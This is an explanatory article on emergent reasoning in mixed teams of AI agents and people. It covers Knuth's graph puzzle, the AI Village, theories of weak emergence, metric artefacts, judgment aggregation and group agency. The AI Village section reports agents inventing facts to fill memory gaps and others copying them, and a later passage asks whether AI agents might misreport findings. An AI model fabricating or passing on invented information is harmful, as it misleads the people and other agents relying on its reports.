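# Emergent reasoning in groups of different AI systems and people

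## Agents that differ and how they are joined

Emergent reasoning in a group of AI systems and people is reasoning that arises from exchanges between members and that no member could do alone. Researchers look for it mostly in teams of language models, and increasingly in groups where models work with people and conventional programs. An example of such a mixed group comes from an episode in mathematics in early 2026.

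Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had spent several weeks on a puzzle about a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The points form an m × m × m grid. Three arrows leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1 and wrapping round to 0 at the edge. The task is to find a rule that works for every m above 2 and sorts all the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved the puzzle for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

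*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and told it to write down its progress after every program it ran. About an hour later, on its 31st exploration, Claude found a rule for odd m, which Stappers tested for every odd m between 3 and 101. Knuth proved the rule correct, and Kim Morrison rewrote the proof for Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Claude got stuck on even m. It did better after Stappers suggested a constraint solver, a conventional search program, but it still found only solutions for individual values of m and no rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, used by Ho Boon Suan, produced a rule for even m from 8 upwards, and GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof of it. Finally, Keston Aquino-Michaels worked with a GPT model and a Claude model that shared data with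 each other, and arrived at a considerably simpler rule for even m.

People, models from two companies, a solver and a proof checker all contributed to this. Knuth's story suggests that the exchange between such members could itself produce reasoning that none of them is capable of alone, but it cannot settle the question. One model did nearly all the searching for the odd case, with some coaching. Two models in contact found the simpler rule for the even case, but a single model had already found a clumsier one, and there is no run of either model alone, with the same time and human help, to compare with the pair. In August 2026 Google (2026) announced that a team of agents running on its own Gemini 3.7 Flash had also solved Knuth's problem. The March solutions had been public for months by then, so this does not establish that the mixture of models was unnecessary.

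### What an agent is

An agent, in the broad sense used here, is any system that takes in information, decides and acts, such as a person or a chess engine. Most of the experiments involve agents built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. On its own, the model only turns text (and often images) into text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers make it into an agent by adding access to tools, some form of memory, and software that carries out the model's output as actions and feeds observations back to it.

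In the AI Village, a long-running project, agents from rival companies share a chat and pursue common goals. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each model receives a prompt containing its instructions, its own memory notes and the latest events. It replies by choosing a tool, such as a click at certain coordinates. A server performs the click, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, after every 40 actions the software has the agent write down what it needs to remember and start a fresh session with those notes. Anything the agent leaves out will be missing from the next prompt unless it chooses to search the project's history.

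*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes an agent more compactly, as a triple (b, p, τ), where b is the underlying model, p is the system prompt (the standing instructions that set its role) and τ is the set of tools. The triple omits what the agent knows about the task at hand, which also matters.

### Deep and thin differences

Agents can differ in any of these parts. We call a difference thin if changing the instructions would let one agent replace the other, and deep if no change of instructions would.

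The deepest differences are between kinds of agent. A language model can propose almost anything but can make a mistake at any point, while Lean only checks proofs and rejects any faulty step, however persuasive. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes agents that combine the two. In the simplest, the model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the cycle repeats. This agent solved the same nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as a more elaborate agent did, but it cost more to run on the hardest ones. Some groups also include people. In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system of many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the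 proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and the laboratory says it has checked the main theorems in Lean.

Agents can also differ in their underlying model. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of how groups of agents generate research ideas, at first gave every agent in a group the same model but a different persona. Its results might have reflected only the model's inability to keep the personas apart. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the work with three agents, one each on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. These models differ in their training data, their architecture and the behaviour their developers trained them towards. Developers can also further train copies of one model on different material. This is a deep difference because it changes the model itself, though the copies still share most of their learning.

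Some researchers define heterogeneity only by the underlying model. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a system heterogeneous if at least two of its agents use different language models. This definition is easy to apply but classifies some groups oddly. It would include a group with ninety-nine copies of one model and a single agent running another, but might exclude a group made up of a mathematician, a proof checker and a team of Gemini agents.

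Differences in tools and information are harder to classify. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the Village's agents, cannot process images, and no instruction would change that. It works through typed commands and sometimes asks other agents for help with anything that needs a mouse and a screen. A difference in information can limit agents just as much while it lasts. In one experiment in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents answer questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions draw on facts from several paragraphs. The agents that extract the facts run on the same small Gemini model but hold different paragraphs, and none of them can report what is in another's paragraph. Giving one agent all the paragraphs would remove this difference, but it would not remove a difference between models. The difference in information lasts only where the material is too long for one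 agent to read, or where somebody has a reason to keep it private.

Agents can also differ in the role they are given. A developer can tell one copy of a model that it is a sceptical reviewer and another that it is a creative designer, and the members of many published "teams" differ only in this way. CAMEL, an early system that *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (2026) cites as typical, had two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo talk to each other, one as an assistant and the other as a user.

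*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves that, under certain conditions, a single agent can simulate a team whose members share one model b and differ only in their role prompts. At each step of the team's work, a rule picks the next member, whose message is drawn from b(· | p, h), the model's distribution over possible messages given that member's role prompt p and the conversation so far h. A single agent that keeps the whole conversation and switches to each role prompt when that role's turn comes draws from the same distribution at every step. By induction, its complete transcript has the same probability distribution as the team's. The proof assumes that the tools behave deterministically, that the rule for taking turns depends only on the visible conversation and the tools' outputs, and that both set-ups choose their words deterministically or from shared randomness.

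The experiments in the same paper support this. With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, one agent playing every role matched the teams' performance on tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and planning. It also cost less, because it could reuse its stored computations for text it had already read, while separate agents would each have to process the shared conversation from scratch.

Two kinds of team escape the proof. If the members see different things, there is no single h for them all. And if a second model joins, its distribution differs from the first one's, and nothing guarantees a prompt that would turn one into the other. (The paper gives a more practical reason for the second exception, that different models cannot share stored computations. That is really a point about cost.)

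Even a deep difference between agents does not guarantee a better answer. In a pilot experiment in the same work, an automatic search designed a workflow that combined GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a single model did just as well. The experiment covered only one pair of small, now old models, so it is weak evidence against mixed groups in general, but it shows that mixing models may not be enough to improve results.

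Prompts can matter a good deal when the agents already differ deeply. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) coded 13,786 messages from 208 runs and found that groups of different models developed much more varied behaviour than groups of copies. Agents in isolation showed almost none of this variation, and a two-line prompt was enough to bring out the full effect in a diverse group. The study measured conduct, such as stepping in when another agent failed, and more varied conduct need not mean better reasoning.

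The literature's terms blur these distinctions. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls a team heterogeneous if its agents run on different models or merely have distinct specialisations, which can be as little as a paragraph of instructions. The survey concludes that heterogeneity consistently improves multi-agent systems. Most of these systems so far run on a single model, so much of the evidence for "diverse" teams concerns copies of one model given different roles.

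### Ways of joining them

The simplest way to combine agents is to aggregate their answers without letting them communicate. For example, five models each answer a multiple-choice question, and a program takes the most common answer. Reid and colleagues compare aggregation to ensembles in machine learning, in which averaging several outputs can cancel individual errors. Because the agents exchange nothing, any improvement from voting does not come from interaction between them.

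Debate adds several rounds in which the same five models read one another's answers and reasons and revise their own. An agent that overlooked a condition in the question may find it in another agent's answer. An agent may also drop a correct answer because the other four agree on a wrong one.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts, hands them to other agents and assembles the results. A research pipeline might send the literature search to one agent and the programming to another. The delegates generally do not see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so a poor division of the work affects everything downstream. In a large case described by Google, 93 subagents with distinct roles built an operating system that could run the video game Doom. They worked from a single prompt and used more than 2.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).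 All the subagents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the differences among them were mostly of the thin sort.

In a shared forum, agents post to a common space, read what others have left there and decide what to do next, without a central coordinator. The space can be a chat room or a set of files. An engineer at Anthropic who ran a team of Claude copies on a software project started each one with no context, so the engineer had them keep detailed progress notes to orient new copies. Companies may end up with a looser version without planning it, when the personnel and finance departments' agents, each with its own standing job, begin to pass requests to each other.

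In the last common arrangement, a person works with an assistant and usually decides what they exchange. Stappers restarted Claude when it stopped on errors, kept reminding it to document its work and proposed the solver. Maximilian Reitbauer, who found a simpler rule for Knuth's odd case, got his proof by pasting text back and forth between a GPT model and a Claude model, which were connected only through him.

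### The AI Village

Real groups mix these forms. The AI Village began in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, counted 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Each had its own computer and memory file, and all could reach one another by group chat, email and shared documents. The organisers add new models from the leading companies as they come out and set goals that last from one to three weeks. The agents have organised a park cleanup, run competing merchandise shops and tried to forecast the future of AI. People mostly intervene little, and by Binksmith's account the organisers send a message to open each goal and perhaps one to four more in a week.

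The agents in this group differ mainly in their underlying models, since nearly all of them run in the same surrounding software. The organisers once added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 running in different software and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. This was an informal comparison of one model, but it fits the view that the model matters more than the software around it.

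Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the project aims to bring out behaviour that standard tests might miss. It has shown that giving agents a channel does not guarantee that they exchange anything. Kozobarich found that the agents write onboarding guides but never direct newcomers to them, and write lessons-learned documents but later rediscover the same lessons. False information can spread further than useful information. When an agent invents something to fill a gap in its memory, other agents may copy it into their own documents and build on it.

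Kozobarich also describes the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, which limits what anyone can conclude from its successes. For example, when DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot see a screen and asks a neighbour to handle it, the two finish a job that DeepSeek could not have done alone, but perhaps the neighbour could have.

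## What counts as an emergent ability

People may call a pair of agents more than the sum of its parts when it finishes a job that one agent could not have done alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that AI researchers use this kind of language for several different things, so nobody can compare their claims or properly dispute them. The phrase can mean that a group outperforms its average member, that it outperforms its best member, that its success depends on an exchange between members, or that nobody could have predicted its success from the members.

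Beating the average is a low bar, since a group can clear it by letting its best member answer every question. Even so, groups of people often miss it. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, asked 146 students to imagine that they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and to rank 12 items by their importance for survival. The students did this alone and then again in 48 groups of about three. Measured against an expert ranking, the groups scored on average 0.21 points below the mean of their own members, which is practically level with it, and 5.50 points below their best member. (The researchers call beating the average "weak cognitive synergy" and beating the best member "strong cognitive synergy". Neither is synergy in the information-theoretic sense.)

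A group's performance can also depend on exchange without exceeding that of its best member. In an experiment by Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012), people in groups that could not collaborate put in less effort and left the work to others. Collaboration removed this problem, and the collaborating groups outperformed both the other groups and people working alone. But they did only about as well as their best member would have done alone, so the experiment gives no sign of an ability that the best member lacked.

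Whether a group's result is predictable is also a separate question from whether it shows an ability. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, as anyone would expect. A committee of experts can fail at a task that each member does well. That failure may be surprising, but it is hardly an ability.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers have argued for a century about whether a whole can have properties that do not follow from its parts. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs additional basic laws to connect brain states with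 experiences.

The weak kind has much less dramatic consequences. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the states of the parts change over time. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. These rules determine everything that follows. But one starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows so irregularly that he knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run the game.

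Chalmers and Bedau mean slightly different things by "weak". Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the lower-level rules, so whether it qualifies depends partly on the observer. Bedau's definition does not depend on what anyone expects or knows, because even a calculator with unlimited power would still have to simulate the system. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain adds to Bedau's account the requirement that the large-scale states be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture them. Without this requirement, a patternless jumble could count as emergent merely because it could not be derived without simulation.

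Claims about groups of agents need only weak emergence. In a team of language models, a program produces every message from text, so someone with the models, the prompts, the tools' outputs and the random numbers used to choose words could rerun the conversation and get the same result. Bedau counts chance events among the external conditions, so randomness does not rule out weak emergence. Adding people to the group makes the rerun impossible in practice, but a claim that the group solves more problems than its members does not depend on whether consciousness follows from physics. Bedau also objects that strong emergence is "uncomfortably like magic" and has no evident use in science.

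Weak emergence is too common to define a group ability. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out exactly what a single large model will write in a long answer is to run it, so an answer it writes alone may be weakly emergent. If a team's discussion leaves its members confused, that confusion may be weakly emergent too. A definition of group ability has to compare the group with its members.

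### A working definition

A group ability is emergent if the group shows it when its members interact, no member shows it alone with the same resources, and it disappears when the exchange between members stops. The idea is old in research on human groups. In 1964, Collins and Guetzkow defined the assembly bonus effect as a result that neither a member working alone nor a combination of individual efforts could have achieved (quoted in *assembly bonus effect in psychology* (2023)).

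"Ability" here means success the group can repeat across a class of tasks. Solving one puzzle is a reason to look for an ability, but it may just be luck.

"The same resources" covers whatever the group was allowed to use, such as time, written output, attempts and tools, but not what makes the members different, such as their training or facts that only one of them holds. Giving one member everything the others knew would remove the difference being studied, though it is useful as a separate comparison. If one member does just as well as the group once it has all the facts, the group's contribution was to bring those facts together. If that member still fails, the group did something more with the facts.

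Researchers can test whether a group's success depends on interaction by preventing its members from communicating and combining their separate answers by a fixed rule, while keeping the members, tasks and resource limits the same. Any success that remains did not come from interaction.

The definition does not require an ability to be surprising. If it did, an ability would stop being emergent once somebody explained it, and the same team's ability could be emergent to a newcomer but not to an expert. Whether anyone can predict a group's abilities is an important question, but it is easier to study if the definition does not depend on the answer.

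Some scientists would find this working definition too permissive. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence requires a new and simpler description of the system. Fluid dynamics, for example, can predict how a liquid behaves from bulk properties such as its mass and pressure, without following each molecule. They would not call a language model's good performance emergent unless it came with new internal representations that simplify the problem in this way. By that standard, the working definition only identifies candidates. Cutting the channel gives some evidence of where an ability comes from, but it does not provide a simpler description of the group.

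### Hard cases

Suppose a bank vault opens only after two officers have each turned their own key. Neither officer can open it alone, however long they have. If the order and timing do not matter, the officers can come on different days and open the vault without ever speaking. Their joint ability does not depend on exchange, so it does not count as emergent. If the keys must turn at the same moment and the officers count down aloud, the countdown is an exchange, so the ability does count. Few people would call opening a vault this way reasoning, so an emergent ability can be quite trivial.

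A mathematician with a calculator can do sums that would be impractical by hand. But the calculator is a tool, and tools count as resources, so the right comparison is with another mathematician who has a calculator, and neither case involves a group. A proof checker such as Lean is harder to classify. A language model that uses Lean is a single agent if Lean counts as a tool, but if Lean counts as a member, the two form a group that may have an ability neither has alone. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, makes the general point that a system can look like a mere sum of its parts when divided up one way but not when divided up another. Researchers therefore need to say who the members are before they run the test and, in doubtful cases, report the result under both classifications.

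A majority vote among three voters who never communicate can be more accurate than the best of them. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This gain of 8.4 percentage points comes from aggregating the votes. It doesn't meet the definition of an emergent ability because there was no exchange between the voters to cut off.

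A thousand copies of one model working independently do not show an emergent ability, even if together they solve a problem that a single copy almost never solves. If a single attempt succeeds only once in 200 times, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is about 99.3%. The group can therefore solve the problem almost every time if it has a reliable way to pick out the correct answer. But one copy given a thousand attempts and the same way to pick would do just as well, and the copies in the group exchange no information.

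The best candidate for an emergent ability is a hint that helps a stuck solver finish. For example, a solver has made no progress for an hour. A colleague who could not have solved the problem either suggests trying a smaller version first, and the solver then finishes. This counts as emergent if the solver would still have failed with the extra time and effort that the colleague spent. The content of the hint also has to matter. If an automatic message to "try something else" would have worked equally well, the solver only needed an interruption. Stappers's suggestion that Claude use a constraint solver on Knuth's puzzle looks like a hint of this kind, but it helped only partly, and nobody ran the same session without it.

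### Is it only division of labour?

A sceptic might accept a case like this and still deny that anything emerged. One agent searched, another checked and a third wrote up the result, and the sceptic could argue that these individual contributions fully explain what the group did.

This would be a good objection to strong emergence, but it does not apply to weak emergence. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives the example of a circuit that oscillates when an inductance, a capacitor and a resistor are connected to a voltage source in the right way. None of the parts oscillates in isolation, yet a theory relates the frequency of the oscillation to their properties. For Wimsatt, a property is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, even if it can be completely explained in terms of the parts.

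He contrasts such circuits with what the biologist Richard Levins called aggregate systems, in which every part affects the whole in the same way and the parts do not interact in any way that matters. The three voters form an aggregate system, since two of them could change places without affecting the count.

Dividing labour does not always give a group an emergent ability. If five agents each translate one chapter of a book, they finish sooner, but one of them could have translated the whole book with five times the resources. By contrast, when a checker's rejection changes what a proposer tries next, the result depends on what they exchange and when, so running them separately would not produce it. This is also division of labour, but calling it that only describes how the ability arises and doesn't show that one member already had it.

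### Could a member have done it with a better prompt?

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a member may have had the ability all along and the researchers failed to bring it out. A language model's performance depends heavily on how people prompt it, so a poor prompt can hide an agent's ability and make it seem to emerge only in the team.

A similar dispute took place over single models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In one of its prompting examples, asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer helped with mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), later concluded that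 supposedly emergent abilities result from memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). On their view, the larger models had mostly become better at using the prompt.

The objection may be too broad when applied to groups. A language model receives another agent's message as more text in its prompt. So whenever a group succeeds, one member could have produced the final answer from a prompt containing everything the others wrote. If such prompts counted, no group could ever have an emergent ability. The same reasoning would imply that a student who can copy out a proof had a latent ability to discover it.

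A fair version of this objection allows only prompts that someone could write without the other members' contributions, and it counts the effort of searching for a good prompt as part of the member's budget. Researchers can test this version, and it is very strong against teams of copies that differ only in their role prompts, which a single agent can simulate under the conditions set out in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. The objection is weaker where the members run on different models or hold different information. But it never goes away entirely, because "no member can do this" always means that no member did it with the prompts and effort that the researchers tried, and a better prompt may later overturn the claim.

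### Sudden jumps and how they are scored

The older use of "emergent abilities", for sudden jumps in performance as single models grow, is now mostly of historical interest, but the debate over it is a cautionary example for research on groups. In a typical case, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Such jumps worried people concerned with safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

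*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, its accuracy is about p to the power L. As models grow, p may rise quite smoothly while accuracy stays close to zero and then rises sharply.

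The same arithmetic applies to any task with 20 steps that must all succeed:

| Success per step | Average number of correct steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 81.8% |

Raising accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds an average of three correct steps out of 20, but it multiplies the success rate on the whole task by about 31. A small test can exaggerate this contrast. An agent with a true success rate of 1.2% has a better than even chance of solving none of 50 test problems, in which case it will appear to lack the ability.

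Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in models of the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits in arithmetic answers instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the correct option highest. The researchers also created jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable cut-off. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress. They doubted that it explained everything, though, because they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

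The scoring explanation does not cover every case, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that it did. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that performance on two large knowledge tests began to improve only once the models' prediction error had fallen below a certain level. This was still true when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and found that their scores on an addition task fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. Some jumps therefore seem to be real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives changes of metric, test data and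 prompt, and if there is evidence of a mechanism behind it.

### The same illusion in groups

Groups can produce this illusion without any model getting larger. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, and a second agent reviews every step and fixes three quarters of the mistakes. The success rate per step rises to 95%, and the success rate on the whole task rises from about 1% to 36%. Researchers who record only finished tasks will see the team regularly complete a task that its members almost never complete alone. If they also scored each step, they would see that the reviewer was fixing many ordinary mistakes, and they could have predicted the team's success rate from the two agents' error rates.

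The improvement in this example is real, and it depends on exchange because the reviewer has to see the steps. It looks like a difference in kind only because of the scoring. A researcher can guard against this by reporting partial as well as complete success, and by using enough problems to distinguish a 1% success rate from zero.

Whether the team in this example has an emergent ability also depends on how the lone agent uses its share of the resources. If reviewing takes as many resources as solving, the lone agent should get twice its original allowance. Using the extra for a second complete attempt would raise its chance of at least one success to only about 2.3%, far below the team's 36%. But if it instead reviewed each step and repaired three quarters of its own mistakes, it would also reach 36%, and the team would have no emergent ability.

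## Whether a group reasons or only its members do

The working definition can identify an ability that a group has and its members lack, but it leaves open whose reasoning produces the result. When a proposer and a checker finish a proof together, the pair may have reasoned as a group, or each agent may have done some of the reasoning and passed on the results. Philosophers have long debated the same question about courts, companies and committees, and the best-known argument for group reasoning starts from a puzzle about voting.

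### The discursive dilemma

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant's conduct breached it (Q). List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take this case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. The judges vote as follows:

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
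| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". Three language models could produce the same contradiction if a program took the most common answer to each question.

If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant goes free. If they vote on P and on Q and draw the conclusion from the results, the defendant is liable. The two methods can conflict even when the members all agree on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the cost is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one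 majority, so the group would approve the sacrifice if it voted on the conditions instead.

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can guarantee complete, consistent and logically closed group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike. Judgments are logically closed when the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts.

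The table is enough to prove this for three judges. If the rule treats all members alike and all propositions alike, the verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many judges support it. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it has already rejected P. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) describes this result as the first of a long line of such theorems.

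Groups can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. They can let one member decide everything. They can discuss until their views line up along a single left-to-right scale, in which case the majority always agrees with the member in the middle. They can require a larger majority, but with three questions it has to be more than two thirds. The three judges would then need to be unanimous, and they would reach no verdict on any question in the table. Or they can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, as in the second way of deciding the contract case.

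### The case for group agents

List and Pettit's later work builds on this result to argue that some groups have minds of their own, in an unmysterious sense. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) restates part of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A group that acts on connected questions needs consistent judgments.
2. If it gets them by voting on premises, it must sometimes accept a conclusion that most of its members reject.
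3. The members' views on a question therefore do not settle the group's view on that question. Their views on other questions matter too.
4. To explain what such a group does, observers have to describe it as having beliefs and goals of its own.
5. If a description is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, there is provisional reason to think that it is true.
6. So there is provisional reason to think that some groups have beliefs and goals of their own.

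The first three steps are fairly safe, though the second applies only to groups that vote on premises. If one member decides everything, the group's view is just that member's view. The three steps require only weak emergence, since the members' judgments and the voting rule together determine what the group concludes. Most of the dispute is about what follows from these steps.

Individualists reply that only the members have beliefs, and that "the court believes" is shorthand for how the judges voted. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) points out that a group's belief may depend on members' attitudes that are weaker than belief. For example, a judge who personally thinks the defendant is not liable may still accept liability as the court's position. The group's view then corresponds to an attitude its members hold on the same question.

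In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen argues against the fourth step. Suppose that all three members of a political party's committee believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two of them oppose cutting emissions. The committee votes on premises, so these two vote against the claim about warming so that it cannot support the cuts. The committee then officially holds a false belief that none of its members holds. Someone who knew the members' aims would have predicted this result, but someone who treated the committee as a rational agent responding to evidence would have predicted the opposite. List and Pettit would address this problem by organising groups so that members have reason to vote honestly, but Moen thinks this works only under ideal conditions.

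Moen's objection is strong for political parties, whose members care about the outcome. It may be weaker for a team of AI agents, depending on whether their training or instructions give them an incentive to misreport their findings.

A group can also hold a view of its own without having an emergent ability. The three judges could send their votes on P and Q to a clerk, who works out the verdict, without ever meeting. The court might then reach a conclusion that most of its judges reject, but only through aggregation, because the judges exchange nothing with each other.

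Such a procedure can still affect accuracy. Suppose that P and Q are both true, and that each of the three judges has an independent 70% chance of being right about each. A single judge then reaches the right conclusion 49% of the time, a majority vote on the conclusion 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote on each premise 61.5% of the time. If P and Q are both false, voting on the premises is slightly less accurate than voting on the conclusion (95.3% against 97.7%), though both are more accurate than a single judge (91%).

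### Thinking spread across a ship's bridge

Courts and committees mostly combine judgments their members have already made. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied a group that works out an answer together, the navigation team of a US Navy ship he calls the Palau. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of the book, describes the team's routine near land. A team of up to ten works out the ship's position about every three minutes. At a signal, two people on opposite sides of the ship take the bearings of three landmarks and report them over an intercom. A recorder writes the bearings in a log and reads them aloud, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is inside the small triangle the lines form. Someone else measures the depth of the water, and senior navigators compare the results with radar and other readings, but no one is aware of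 everything that is going on.

Hutchins treats the whole team, with its charts and instruments, as one computing system. The person taking a bearing only has to find a landmark, read a scale and speak at the right moment. Most of the calculation happens as information passes from the scale to the log and the chart. He argues that a group's organisation gives it cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of its members. But when he simulated communities of small neural networks, he found that increasing communication between members could make things worse.

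In the same symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour reads Hutchins as showing that cognition has nothing to do with individual minds. Adams and Aizawa make the standard objection to claims like this in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, where they argue against the philosopher Andy Clark's view that pencil and paper can be part of a person's thinking. A pencil helps a mathematician get the answer, but it does not follow that the pencil is part of the mathematician's mind. Adams and Aizawa call this mistaken inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their paper *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* adds that people who make such claims pay too little attention to what makes a process cognitive.

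This is a good reason not to credit the ship with a mind. But Hutchins needs only the weaker claim that the team works out the ship's position by a process no member carries out alone. That claim doesn't settle whether the team has an emergent ability. A fair test would compare the team with a lone navigator who had the same charts and instruments, and as much working time as all the team's members combined. In open water that person might manage, but near land the ship would keep moving while they hurried from one side to the other. Hutchins's study is an ethnography, so it describes how the team works but doesn't measure how much worse one navigator would do.

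### Teams of AI systems as agents

List's 2021 paper extends the idea of group agency to AI. List defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Companies and AI systems can each meet these conditions, so List describes a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence with social instead of electronic hardware. Many groups are not agents, including the pedestrians on a street and workers on strike. List explains the strikers' joint action by what each of them does.

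A team of AI agents could itself be an agent, and would be a better candidate if it kept a common record of what it had learned, pursued a common goal and acted on both. Having a program count the votes of five models would not be enough to make them a group agent. The AI Village is a doubtful case because its agents keep rediscovering lessons they have already written down, which makes it hard to credit the group with lasting beliefs. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) sets a stricter standard, which includes a recognised voice through which the group can make and keep commitments.

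Whether a group counts as an agent can affect who answers for the harm it does. List gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Treating the company itself as responsible would have filled that gap. Philosophers now ask the same question about groups made up of people and AI systems. A 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group agent can be blameworthy.

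### Voices inside one model

A single model might also contain something like a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in reasoning models, which learn through trial and reward to write a long chain of thought before answering. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models built from the same base models. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to search each chain of thought for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering a question, switching point of view, or objecting to an earlier step.

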